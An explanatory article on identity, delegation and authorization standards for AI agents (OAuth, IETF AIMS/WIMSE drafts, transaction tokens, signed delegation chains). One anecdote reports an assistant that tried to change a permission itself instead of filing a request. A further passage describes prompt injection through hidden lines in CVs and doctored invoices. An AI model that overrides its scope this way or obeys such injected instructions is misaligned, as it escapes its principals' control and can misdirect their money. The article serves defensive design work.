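# Cryptographic identity for AI agents and the governance of actions delegated to them

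## Agents, principals and delegated authority

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and acts through tools (a payment service, a database, an email account) until a task ends. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the party that deploys it and holds the account it runs under. The principal and operator are sometimes the same party. Programs have acted for people for decades, but they mostly received instructions through button clicks and form fields. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent has to work out from free-form text, scans or recordings what its user wants and how much authority the user meant to delegate.

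An accounts clerk, Dana, might ask an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800. The agent would read the amount and the supplier's bank details from the invoice, then send a payment order to the bank. Dana is the agent's principal, and Dana's employer is its operator. The money also belongs to the employer, so Dana can delegate to the agent only as much authority as the employer gives an accounts clerk.

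The bank has to decide quickly whether to move the money. It needs to know whether the order comes from an agent its customer has authorized, which employee the agent is acting for, and whether the permission covers a payment of this size to this payee. The employer needs to know which of its agents sent the order, whether Dana asked for it, whether a clerk may approve $4,800 alone, and whether the bank's payment matched the invoice. When the supplier complains six months later that no money came, an investigator has to establish all of these facts from records that nobody could have edited in the meantime.

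Security engineers divide this work into authentication, authorization and auditability. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) defines authentication as confirming an identity, authorization as determining what that identity may do, and auditability as everyone involved being able to check that the credentials and claims are unaltered. An audit also needs a log of what happened. When an agent makes a payment, the bank must authenticate both the software and the person it acts for. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. For example, an employer can be certain that an employee signed in this morning without knowing whether the employee approved a particular payment.

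### Delegation and impersonation

The quick way to equip the agent is to give it Dana's password, or to let it work in a browser where Dana has already signed in. The bank then sees Dana and nobody else. This is impersonation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard, define it as one party receiving another's rights within some context and being indistinguishable from that other party there. The context can be narrow, an hour or a single use, and the system that issued the credential may well know about the arrangement. The service at the receiving end need not. For the $4,800 payment, impersonation leaves a log line like this one, much simplified:

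`10:42:07 user=dana action=pay amount=4800 payee=supplier-118 result=ok`

Under delegation the agent keeps an identity of its own and acts as Dana's representative, with some part of Dana's rights. The same payment then leaves this:

`10:42:07 user=dana agent=invoice-agent-7 action=pay amount=4800 payee=supplier-118 result=ok`

When the agent makes a payment by impersonating Dana, the log line is the same as if Dana had entered the payment by hand. An investigator who has only that line cannot tell whether Dana or the agent acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that the investigator also cannot tell Dana's own act from an unexpected route the agent took to finish its task.

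Another shortcut is to run the agent under a powerful shared account, which a company may do because it gets the demonstration working. The log then records `user=svc-payments` and doesn't mention Dana. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes the resulting lack of any record of who wanted the change or who approved it.

The delegation line is better than either, but it records only that Dana had given the agent some authority and that the agent used it. It doesn't show whether Dana asked for this payment or for something else an hour earlier. Anyone can also type `agent=invoice-agent-7` into a message, so the bank needs evidence that an impostor could not produce before it can rely on that field.

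### Signatures and signed tokens

Digital signatures supply such evidence. The signer's computer generates a pair of mathematically related keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer can hand to anyone. Two procedures use them. For a message *m*,

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

Anyone with the public key can run the check. With keys of adequate length, producing a valid *s* without the private key would take more computation than an attacker can perform. Signing usually starts by running the message through a hash function, which condenses text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the message produces a completely different fingerprint. So if the agent signs an order for $4,800 and someone changes it to $48,000 in transit, verification fails.

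A successful signature check proves only that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. To link the key to "invoice-agent-7", the bank needs a trustworthy record of which agent holds which key. The check also doesn't establish whether the signed statement is true.

A signed token is a short message that states details such as who issued it, whom it concerns and when it expires, with the issuer's signature attached. A bank that has the issuer's public key can check the token immediately. The agent carries the token but cannot change its terms, because raising a limit from $5,000 to $50,000, for example, would invalidate the signature.

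### OAuth in its simplest form

The usual way to issue access tokens on the web is OAuth, which is older than AI agents. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the next version, describes the practice that OAuth replaced. A customer who wanted a budgeting program to read bank transactions had to give it the bank password. The program stored the password and could do anything the customer could. To cut it off, the customer had to change the password, which also cut off every other program that used it.

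OAuth involves four parties: the user, the client (the software requesting access), the authorization server (which issues tokens) and the service that holds the money or the data. Here the client is Dana's agent, and the bank runs both the authorization server and the payment service. Assuming the employer has given Dana a login at the bank, a common version of the process works as follows.

1. The agent directs Dana's browser to the authorization server, with a request for permission to make payments.
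2. Dana signs in there and approves. The agent never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a temporary code.
4. The agent authenticates itself to the authorization server and trades the code for an access token.
5. The agent sends the payment order to the payment service together with the token. The service checks the token and pays.

The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, written as a list of terms that the authorization server has defined, such as `payments:create`. The payment service has to enforce the scope, but as Hardt and colleagues explain, the authorization server evaluates the rules when it creates the token, and the service afterwards needs only to validate the token. This is efficient and mostly harmless for a budgeting program, but an agent with a `payments:create` token can pay the supplier's invoice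 and make any other payment the service will accept until the token expires. Dana approved a type of action, possibly before the agent had opened the invoice.

Basic OAuth also does not clearly identify which agent is calling. The draft lets each authorization server decide whether and how to verify the identity of a client or its operator. The token exchange standard allows one token to identify both the user and the agent, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to do this across token types.

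### Stolen tokens and proof of possession

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. If the agent's token leaks through a log file or a compromised service, whoever obtains it can order payments until it expires, and the bank will still record those payments under Dana and invoice-agent-7.

Proof of possession ties a token to a key, so a thief who copies the token but not the private key cannot use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out a method in which the agent presents a public key when it requests a token, and the authorization server binds the token to that key. With every later request, the agent signs a fresh statement containing the type of request, the destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the bound key and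 refuses the request if anything fails to match.

The statement leaves out the body of the request, which normally contains the amount and the payee. Encrypting the connection protects those details in transit but leaves no lasting evidence that this key ordered this payment. To provide that evidence, the agent would have to sign the order itself. Fett and colleagues also exclude cases where hostile code runs inside the client, because such code can use the key without stealing it. The bank faces much the same problem when someone talks an agent into a bad payment, because the key is still where it should be and the signature is valid.

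### Why a valid identity is not enough

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of this problem. It describes how a program with all its permissions in order destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. Staff had given it permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the bills.

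Hardy traced the problem, which involved no forgery, to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, with no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that each identify a particular file and carry permission to write to it. Users would pass the compiler a capability for their own output file, and could not pass one for the billing file because they had none.

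Dana's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has Dana's authority to pay, but it takes the account number from a document that someone else wrote. If a fraudster has changed that number, the agent uses Dana's authority to pay the fraudster. Human clerks fall for this too. Something like a capability would help. If the agent only had permission to pay $4,800 to this supplier's known account, a doctored invoice could do little harm.

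Prompt injection makes the deputy much easier to confuse. The attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model acts on them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. An invoice could carry a similar hidden line saying that the supplier has changed banks.

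Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database never executes the rest. A language model has no such division, because it receives the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent the attack. David C advises designers to limit what a misled model can do with checks that do not depend on a model.

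He passes on a rule that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Taken literally, this would stop Dana's agent from paying any invoice it had read, since suppliers have no right to take money from the employer's account. A workable version might let the agent propose a payment while a separate program compares the payee with the employer's own supplier records and the amount with Dana's limit. This check would catch the stranger's account number but miss an inflated sum to the right supplier if the sum stayed under the limit. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's design tenets similarly separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

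An agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. Writing in Biometric Update about verified users, a product developer recalls testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permission itself instead of filing a request.

### Four questions about one payment

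Suppose the doctored invoice works, and $4,800 goes to a stranger. The bank's log reads:

`10:42:07 user=dana agent=invoice-agent-7 action=pay amount=4800 payee=acct-60213 result=ok`

Every field is accurate. The key used for the request can identify which agent acted, as long as someone has kept a reliable record of who held that key. Dana was the person behind the agent in the sense that Dana signed in and granted the authority, but a sign-in at nine o'clock is poor evidence that Dana made a decision at 10:42.

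Dana asked for a payment to supplier-118, but the bank paid acct-60213. Only a record of what Dana approved, kept separately from the agent's report of it, would reveal the difference.

Hardy asked who was responsible for the lost billing file and found no simple culprit, since the compiler's code had been correct until someone widened its permissions. Dana's case has more candidates: Dana, the employer that let an agent take account numbers from invoices, the company that built the agent, the bank, and the fraudster. Cryptography can establish whose key signed the order, but contracts and courts determine how to divide the loss.

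## How the IETF draft proves which agent is calling and for whom

A bank can rely on `agent=invoice-agent-7` only if somebody keeps a trustworthy record of which key belongs to that agent. Companies already keep such records for workloads, the small programs that make up their server software. Thousands of workloads may call one another without human supervision. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent is also a workload, and that the standards companies use for workloads, combined with OAuth, can identify agents without a new protocol.

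The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, most of which sell identity or security products. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below it. From bottom to top, the layers are the identifier, credentials, the process for issuing them, authentication, authorization and monitoring.

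### A name and a short-lived key

Each agent has exactly one identifier, which resembles a web address. Its format comes from the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group. The first part gives the trust domain, a set of systems under one security policy, and the rest identifies a workload within it. Many companies already use a compatible scheme called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), under which Dana's agent might be `spiffe://employer.example/invoice-agent-7`. The identifier must stay the same as long as the identity exists, because permissions and audit records refer to it.

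Anyone can copy a name, so the employer's identity system also issues a credential that ties the name to a key. This can be a certificate of the kind websites use, or a signed token called a Workload Identity Token. Much simplified, the token contains:

```
issuer:   employer.example
subject:  spiffe://employer.example/invoice-agent-7
key:      (the agent's public key)
expires:  11:00
```

The private key stays with the agent. Someone who copies the token learns the agent's name but cannot impersonate it, because every use requires a fresh signature made with that key. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping the key in protected hardware where possible, but do not require it. They also allow one SPIFFE format that is a bearer token, which a thief could use until it expired.

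Before issuing the credential, the identity system examines the agent and the machine it runs on. Kasselman and colleagues call this posture assessment. The system might compare the program's code with a known fingerprint, look up where the company's deployment software placed the agent, or get signed evidence from the processor that the agent is running in a protected environment. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which name goes into it and how long it lasts. Each company chooses its own checks, so the bank can't tell from a valid signature alone how closely the employer examined the agent. The checks cover only the software and its surroundings, so an agent that passes them all can still act on a doctored invoice.

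The identity system can repeat the checks each time it renews the credential. The employer can shut an agent out by not renewing its credential and letting the last one expire, although the draft also provides for risk warnings that cut off access sooner.

Many agents instead use a static API key, a string of characters that a service issues once and accepts from anyone who presents it. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern. The key is a bearer credential that doesn't identify its holder, it usually lasts a long time, and it is hard to replace because every program that uses it has to change at once. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post drawn from public comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that developers often leave such keys readable in configuration files and logs. It also acknowledges that people use static keys because they are often the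 fastest way to get an agent working.

The draft forbids giving the language model access to any credential. A model can reveal text it has been given, and an attacker can use prompt injection to make it do so. Under this rule, the model produces a proposal such as "pay supplier-118 $4,800", and ordinary code outside the model fetches the token, signs the request and sends it. This separation is harder to keep on an employee's laptop, where an agent that can run commands may be able to open files that contain keys. Even a perfect separation only prevents the model from leaking the credential. The model still chooses the payee, and the code will sign the request unless another check blocks it.

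### Proving possession to the bank

The agent must prove to the bank that it controls its key, and the most common way to do this is mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the agent presents one too, and each side proves in the opening exchange that it holds the private key matching its certificate. The bank has then authenticated the sender of anything that arrives over that connection.

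Large services often put a gateway or load balancer in front of their programs. The gateway ends the encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a second connection to the program behind it. The bank's payment program then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. It can get the agent's name only if the gateway passes it along, and it has to trust the gateway to pass along the right one.

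WIMSE has two methods that put the proof in the message, so that it can pass through the gateway intact. In the first, the agent signs a proof token with its private key and attaches it to the message. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's Workload Identity Token. It can also contain a hash of another token, so that the two tokens work only together.

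In the second method, HTTP Message Signatures, the agent signs parts of the request itself. WIMSE's version requires the signature to cover the request method, the path, the Workload Identity Token and a hash of the request's body. The body contains the amount and the payee, which the DPoP method leaves unsigned. If the bank stores the order with its WIMSE signature and the credential, it can show six months later that the key of invoice-agent-7 signed an order for $4,800 to that account, but it would have the same evidence if the key had signed an order to a fraudster's account.

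Neither method ties the message to the connection it came in on. A thief who captures a complete signed request can therefore resend it, so the bank has to refuse repeats, stale messages and messages meant for someone else. Gateways also rewrite addresses, which can break a signature that covers them. IETF minutes from July 2026 describe a fix that moves the intended recipient into the signature's own parameters, so that rewriting the address no longer breaks the signature. The same revision lets a service tie its signed reply to the request, which prevents an attacker from pairing a genuine reply with a different request.

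### From Dana's approval to an access token

All of this identifies the agent. The bank learns about Dana through OAuth, in much the way the first section described, but Kasselman and colleagues tighten two of the steps. Dana should sign in with something that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and the agent should authenticate with its short-lived workload credential instead of a fixed secret. The access token then looks something like this:

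```
iss:        auth.bank.example
client_id:  invoice-agent-7
sub:        dana
aud:        payments.bank.example
scope:      payments:create
exp:        11:00
```

`iss` is the issuer, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time. `client_id` identifies the agent, and `sub`, short for subject, identifies Dana, the principal. The authorization server's signature covers both names, and the payment service must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request. For example, the bank could let Dana pay up to $20,000 directly but let an agent pay only up to $5,000 on Dana's behalf. When an agent acts only for itself, `sub` normally contains the agent's own name.

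The token does not refer to the $4,800 invoice, so a thief who could use it would not be limited to that payment. The draft does not itself require access tokens to be tied to a key, but refers implementers to OAuth's general security guidance.

### A transaction token for one payment

The bank's payment service may consist of a dozen programs, including one to check the balance, one to screen for fraud and one to move the money. If each program passes Dana's access token to the next, a copy can leak from any of their log files or crash dumps, and whoever finds it can start a new payment for a different sum. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend exchanging the access token, soon after it reaches the bank, for a transaction token that carries the details of one transaction and works only within the bank's systems.

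The exchange creates a new problem, because the program that asks for the transaction token is the bank's gateway. Two hops further on, the agent's name may have vanished. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes to keep it in a field called `act`, for actor, which comes from the token exchange standard of Jones and colleagues. The bank's token service copies the agent's name from `client_id` into `act`, and the result looks like this:

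```
txn:     payment-88213
sub:     dana
act:     { sub: invoice-agent-7 }
tctx:    { action: pay, amount: 4800, payee: supplier-118 }
req_wl:  gateway.bank.example
exp:     10:47
```

The fraud-screening program can now see the amount, that an agent is paying on Dana's behalf, and that the request came through the gateway. If a compromised program inside the bank changes the amount from 4800 to 48000, the signature check fails. Raut's own example token lasts five minutes.

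The amount in `tctx`, the transaction context, comes from the order the bank received, which Dana may never have seen. If the agent took a fraudster's account number from the invoice, the transaction token will contain `payee: acct-60213`, and the bank's signature will protect that number from alteration until the transfer.

The consequences of theft differ a good deal between these credentials:

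| What the thief copies | What the thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| Static API key | Call the service as the agent until somebody replaces the key |
| Workload Identity Token | Learn the agent's name |
| Proof token | Try it again with the same recipient before it expires, which works only if the recipient fails to check for repeats |
| Complete signed request | Send the same order again, if the bank fails to check for repeats, but not change it |
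| Bearer access token | Order any payment within its scope until it expires |
| Access token tied to a key | Nothing without the private key |
| Transaction token | Present the same payment, unchanged, to the bank's internal programs for a few minutes |

None of these limits holds against someone who takes over the agent's process and can use its key.

### Crossing from the employer to the bank

The example so far assumes that Dana has a login at the bank. The employer may prefer that staff sign in only to its own system, where it can close an account on the day somebody leaves. The draft handles this with chaining, in which one organisation's authorization server confirms a user's identity to another's.

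1. The agent holds a token from the employer's authorization server that names both Dana and the agent. It exchanges this for a signed grant addressed to the bank's authorization server.
2. It presents the grant to the bank's authorization server.
3. That server checks the employer's signature, applies the bank's own rules and issues an access token for the payment service.

A variant for large companies starts with the proof of sign-in that the employer's identity provider issued when Dana logged in that morning. It suits cases where every service involved already trusts that provider, and Dana doesn't have to sign in again.

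With chaining, the bank never deals with Dana. Its evidence that Dana is behind the order is a statement signed by the employer. This may be enough between a bank and a corporate customer, because their contract can settle who pays if the statement is false. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (draft, August 2026) covers the harder case of two organisations with no such agreement. Authority should never grow as one agent hands work to another. But often only the token issuer's policy enforces this, and an outsider cannot confirm from the token alone that a later agent has no more authority than an earlier one.

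### What the agent context adds

Raut also proposes an optional field, `agentic_ctx`, that describes the agent in more detail. One part lists the model the agent uses, the agent's version number and a hash of its instructions and core logic. Another covers the security of the machine the agent runs on, and a third gives the agent's workload identifier and the node it started from. A bank could use the field to refuse large payments from any agent whose instructions differ from a version the bank had reviewed.

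The agent does not fill in the field itself. The token service checks signed evidence from the hardware and takes the workload identifier from the authenticated connection. For the hash it looks the agent up in a registry and copies what the developer registered. Raut presents this as protection against tampering, since a compromised agent cannot supply a false hash. It has an awkward side, though. The token contains the hash of the registered instructions even if the running agent has different ones, so the hash is evidence of what should be running. Only the hardware evidence bears on what is running, and only if it covers the agent's instructions as well as the machine. (The hash in Raut's example is the fingerprint of an empty file, which is presumably a placeholder. Nobody could tell without looking it up, and that is rather the point of having the registry.)

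The field might well be blank for Dana's payment. Raut makes all of it optional because a company may not be able to get these details about an agent from outside its own systems, and the employer's agent is outside the bank's.

When several agents share a task, Raut's later version has the token service replace the transaction token at each handover. The service updates `agentic_ctx` but leaves `sub` and `act` unchanged. If invoice-agent-7 hands the payment to a helper, `act` still contains invoice-agent-7. Under the token exchange standard, however, `act` identifies the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside it. An investigator who reads a log using the wrong convention will blame the wrong agent. McGuinness has complained that OAuth specifications treat actors inconsistently, and this looks like another example.

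### Is an agent a workload?

*Assembly Required*, Lombardo's account of how the draft came about, argues that the industry already has most of the parts it needs and has mainly lacked a plan for putting them together. Lombardo says some parts are still missing, including a good way for a person to approve an action during a task and a way to use transaction tokens across trust domains. Lombardo also says agents differ from other workloads because they choose their tools while running, a single task often crosses several organisations, and some copies run for seconds while others run for days.

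The first of these differences is the most serious problem for the idea. A payroll program does roughly the same thing every month, so its identifier is also a fair guide to its behaviour, and a security team can write narrow rules for it. Invoice-agent-7 might look up one invoice in a database and write to a stranger about the next. The employer could also swap the model inside it without changing its name. An employee number doesn't predict conduct either, but it is still useful for telling employees apart, and an agent's identifier seems useful in the same way. The comparison is a weaker defence of the permissions attached to the identifier, because a company relies on training, supervision and the threat of dismissal to keep its staff within bounds, and it has to find substitutes for all of these for an agent.

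Some engineers doubt the premise on other grounds. At the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, according to the minutes, one participant asked whether the draft could separate the agent from the workload, and another withheld support because it conflated definitions. A third doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether software with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. Many agents today are like that. Some run on a laptop under the user's own account, with no identity system available to issue them credentials.

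Even where the premise holds, the identifier could refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Suppose two copies of the invoice agent are running, one for Dana and one for a colleague, and someone has hijacked the second. If both are identified as invoice-agent-7, the bank can tell them apart in its log only by the person in `sub`, and it could not tell them apart at all if both worked for Dana. OAuth's `client_id` has usually identified the software, while workload systems can identify individual copies. A separate IETF draft would add a signed token for the running copy, which the agent would present alongside its usual client identity.

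The problem is worse when an agent starts subagents to do parts of a job. A presenter in Vienna said that subagents act under the identity of the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from the parent. An AIMS author asked how subagents could share a credential that required proof of possession. The question is fair for subagents on separate machines, but those running inside the parent's process can probably use its key without copying it.

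The largest gap is between what Dana asks for and what the agent requests permission to do. Dana might type "pay whatever is due to our suppliers this week". The draft calls this instruction the agent's mission. Under the draft, a planning step turns the mission into a list of resources and permissions before the agent asks for access, but how that step works is out of scope. In practice a language model may well do the planning, so the same component that an invoice can mislead would also decide how much authority to request. The authorization server can refuse or ask Dana to confirm, and a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. But a server that receives a request for `payments:create` cannot compare it with the sentence Dana typed, so every token in the chain could be valid even if the agent is pursuing a task Dana never gave it.

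### From individual draft to working-group document

Lombardo traces the draft to conversations at the IETF's November 2025 meeting in Montreal, where engineers kept proposing new identity schemes for agents from scratch. By June 2026 its authors were asking WIMSE to adopt it. The minutes of an online meeting that month, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), show broad support. Yaron Sheffer, who works on several of the group's other documents, wanted the work but thought the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer could not tell from it whether the WIMSE parts could stand alone or where they needed OAuth. Others worried about the group's backlog. Kasselman, the draft's first author, is also one of the group's chairs, and another chair, Justin Richer, promised in July to ask the group whether to adopt the draft.

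According to the IETF's record, WIMSE adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by 9 September a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the July text. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, which may still change a great deal. The specifications it relies on were also unfinished. In July the one for workload credentials was in its last round of comments within the group, and the one for proof tokens had not progressed since the previous meeting. Lombardo is right that much of the stack, especially SPIFFE and OAuth, already runs in production, but the newer WIMSE pieces, including the signatures that cover a payment's amount, were less complete.

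Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November again discussed the distinction between software and its running copies, and how imprecisely OAuth has treated it. Flanagan's own concern is the opposite of the bank's, that identifiers stable enough for an audit are also stable enough to track a person from one service to another. Flanagan imagines a traveller whose agent looks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs all of that information, and a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. Under the July text of AIMS, implementers are to put as little personal information in tokens as they can, but they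 must also keep audit records that name the agent and the person behind it, if there is one.

A second session in San Francisco dealt directly with tracing agents. Kühlewind (2026) had proposed it in May in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that agents now act for people across many services and organisations, which makes it hard to audit them or hold anyone accountable. The IETF declined the request in July, but the November programme included the subject as a "birds of a feather" session, where IETF participants explore whether a topic deserves a working group.

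### A profile for hosted agents

AIMS assumes that each agent will get its own credential. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) explains why this often fails on platforms that host many agents for each customer. An employee can create an agent for a chat channel in a minute, but usually cannot set up credentials at the services the agent will use. The customer's agents therefore all end up sharing one credential, and the services cannot identify which agent did what. Carleton works for Anthropic and describes the August draft as an early personal exploration that does not represent the company's position.

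Under Carleton's scheme, an administrator at the customer authorizes each outside service once to accept statements the platform signs on the customer's behalf. The platform can then create agents freely. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement containing the agent's identifier and properties such as its team and role. The service's authorization server accepts the agent, even if it has never seen that agent before, and issues an access token. Employees can rename an agent, but its identifier never changes and is never reassigned, so old log entries still identify the right agent.

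This solves the practical problem but proves less. In the basic design, agents have no keys of their own, so a valid signature shows that the platform vouched for the agent, whereas under AIMS it would show that the agent's own key was in use. The signed statement is a bearer grant, so a thief could exchange it for an access token before it expires (five minutes in Carleton's example). Carleton lists proof of possession as future work. The draft also covers only agents that act on their own behalf. A service could use it to learn that the "Support Triage Agent" made a change, but would need another mechanism to identify a principal such as Dana.

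Federation in the other direction is further along. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' programs sign in to their platforms with short-lived workload credentials instead of static API keys.

### What NIST asked and what it heard

The IETF writes protocols, and NIST wants to show companies how to use them. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project in February and invited comments until 2 April. It listed OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidate standards, along with the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and SCIM, which is used to create and remove accounts across many systems.

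Several of their questions concern gaps in AIMS. They asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to give an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also asked how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. The paper limited the first project to agents inside enterprises and left out those from untrusted outside sources. The employer's case is easier because it controls the agent and many of the systems around it. The bank has to deal with the outside agents that the project left out.

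*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November talk by NIST's digital identity lead, reports more than 600 formal responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. It cites Galluzzo as saying that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and that more of them favoured extensions. This gives the AIMS approach some support, but a count of comments is weak evidence about engineering, and companies that sell the existing standards had a strong incentive to respond.

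NIST has since widened the project to include consumers' agents. NIST explained in an August post that these are harder because a company has little or no control over the agent a customer brings, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has given it a password. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a public summary of the comments and a rolling review of new ones instead of fixed deadlines. The page's title now uses SI, for "super intelligence", where the paper's used AI. The demonstration was still at the planning stage in November.

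Galluzzo said the first priorities were to identify agents, distinguish them from people and work out how to establish that a person has delegated authority to an agent. For the last of these, AIMS relies on Dana's name in the `sub` field, which an authorization server wrote after Dana signed in. Dana has not signed anything that names the agent or describes its task.

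## Signed delegation records that trace authority back to a person

In January 2025, about a year before AIMS appeared, South and colleagues proposed a remedy in which a user like Dana signs a statement that names the agent and limits what it may do. They wanted a service such as the bank to verify that a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

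Their design extends OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer that many websites run on top of OAuth. It uses three credentials:

- The **user's ID token** contains information about Dana. It is the same token that an ordinary sign-in produces, and the identity provider signs it.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also list the agent's capabilities and limitations, such as being unable to process video.
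- The **delegation token** contains the agent's permissions, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. Dana signs it.

The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Dana's permission to a different agent, because changing them would invalidate Dana's signature. The list of limitations can show when a person should review the agent's work. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician and writes a diagnosis without watching a specialist's video assessment. If the record had stated that the agent could not process video, the portal could have sent the case to a person for review.

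### From Dana's sentence to an enforceable rule

Dana might write "pay what we owe our suppliers this week, but nothing over $5,000". Payment software cannot enforce a sentence, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate it into a structured rule. Dana reviews the rule, and ordinary software enforces it. The result might be:

```
action:           pay
payee:            approved suppliers only
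max_per_payment:  5000
expires:          Friday 17:00
```

The generated rule includes two choices that Dana did not make. It adds a list of approved suppliers, which Dana never mentioned but which is probably an improvement. "Nothing over $5,000" could also mean $5,000 for the whole week, and Dana may approve the rule without noticing that it uses the other reading. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers will miss such errors, especially in long policies, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write an overly permissive rule.

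South and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing limits on resources, such as accounts, files and services, which software can list exactly. They would treat limits on tasks, such as "only pay what we owe", as guidance for the agent, since these are harder to express as rules. The list of approved suppliers is the part of Dana's rule that best fits this advice.

### Recording a chain of agents

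Dana's agent might be an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among others, and hand the payment to a sub-agent. South calls this recursive delegation in the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper. The bank at the end of the chain has to verify the whole path back to Dana, and the sub-agent's credential alone is not enough for that.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), a method from the Auckland company Helixar for recording the delegation path.

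1. Dana authorizes a task. A system called the issuer, which would usually belong to Dana's employer, creates a token containing Dana's identifier, a session number, an expiry time and the scope. The scope includes Dana's request in plain language and can list permitted tools and a maximum number of handovers, or hops.
2. The issuer signs all of this. The result is the root signature.
3. The orchestrator adds a numbered hop with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. A new signature covers the hop and the root signature.
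4. The sub-agent adds a second hop. Its signature also covers the first hop and that hop's signature.

In simplified notation:

*root* = Sign(key, header, principal, scope)

*s*₁ = Sign(key, *root*, hop 1)

*s*₂ = Sign(key, *root*, hop 1, *s*₁, hop 2)

In the March version, a verifier checks the protocol version and expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the number of hops and finally the session. It needs only the issuer's public key, the current time and the session number, so it can work offline. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds.

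Changing Dana's request invalidates the root signature, and editing, inserting or reordering a hop invalidates the signatures from that point on. Deleting a hop from the middle also leaves a gap in the numbering. However, each signature covers only what came before it, so someone who deletes the last hop leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. An agent can also act without adding a hop, and an investigator would discover this only by comparing the token with the bank's log.

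Despite the protocol's name, Dana does not have to sign anything. In version 0.1, the issuer's key produces every signature, including those on the hops. A valid hop therefore proves that the issuer recorded a handover, but the investigator has to trust the issuer about which agent made it. Dalugoda planned to give agents their own keys in version 0.2.

In the October revision of the *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* specification, Dalugoda (2026) makes HDP purely an audit record, which a service must not use to grant or refuse a request. Dalugoda argues that a second access check alongside the service's own would give attackers another way in. The revision drops the expiry, session, replay and revocation checks that earlier versions ran before an action.

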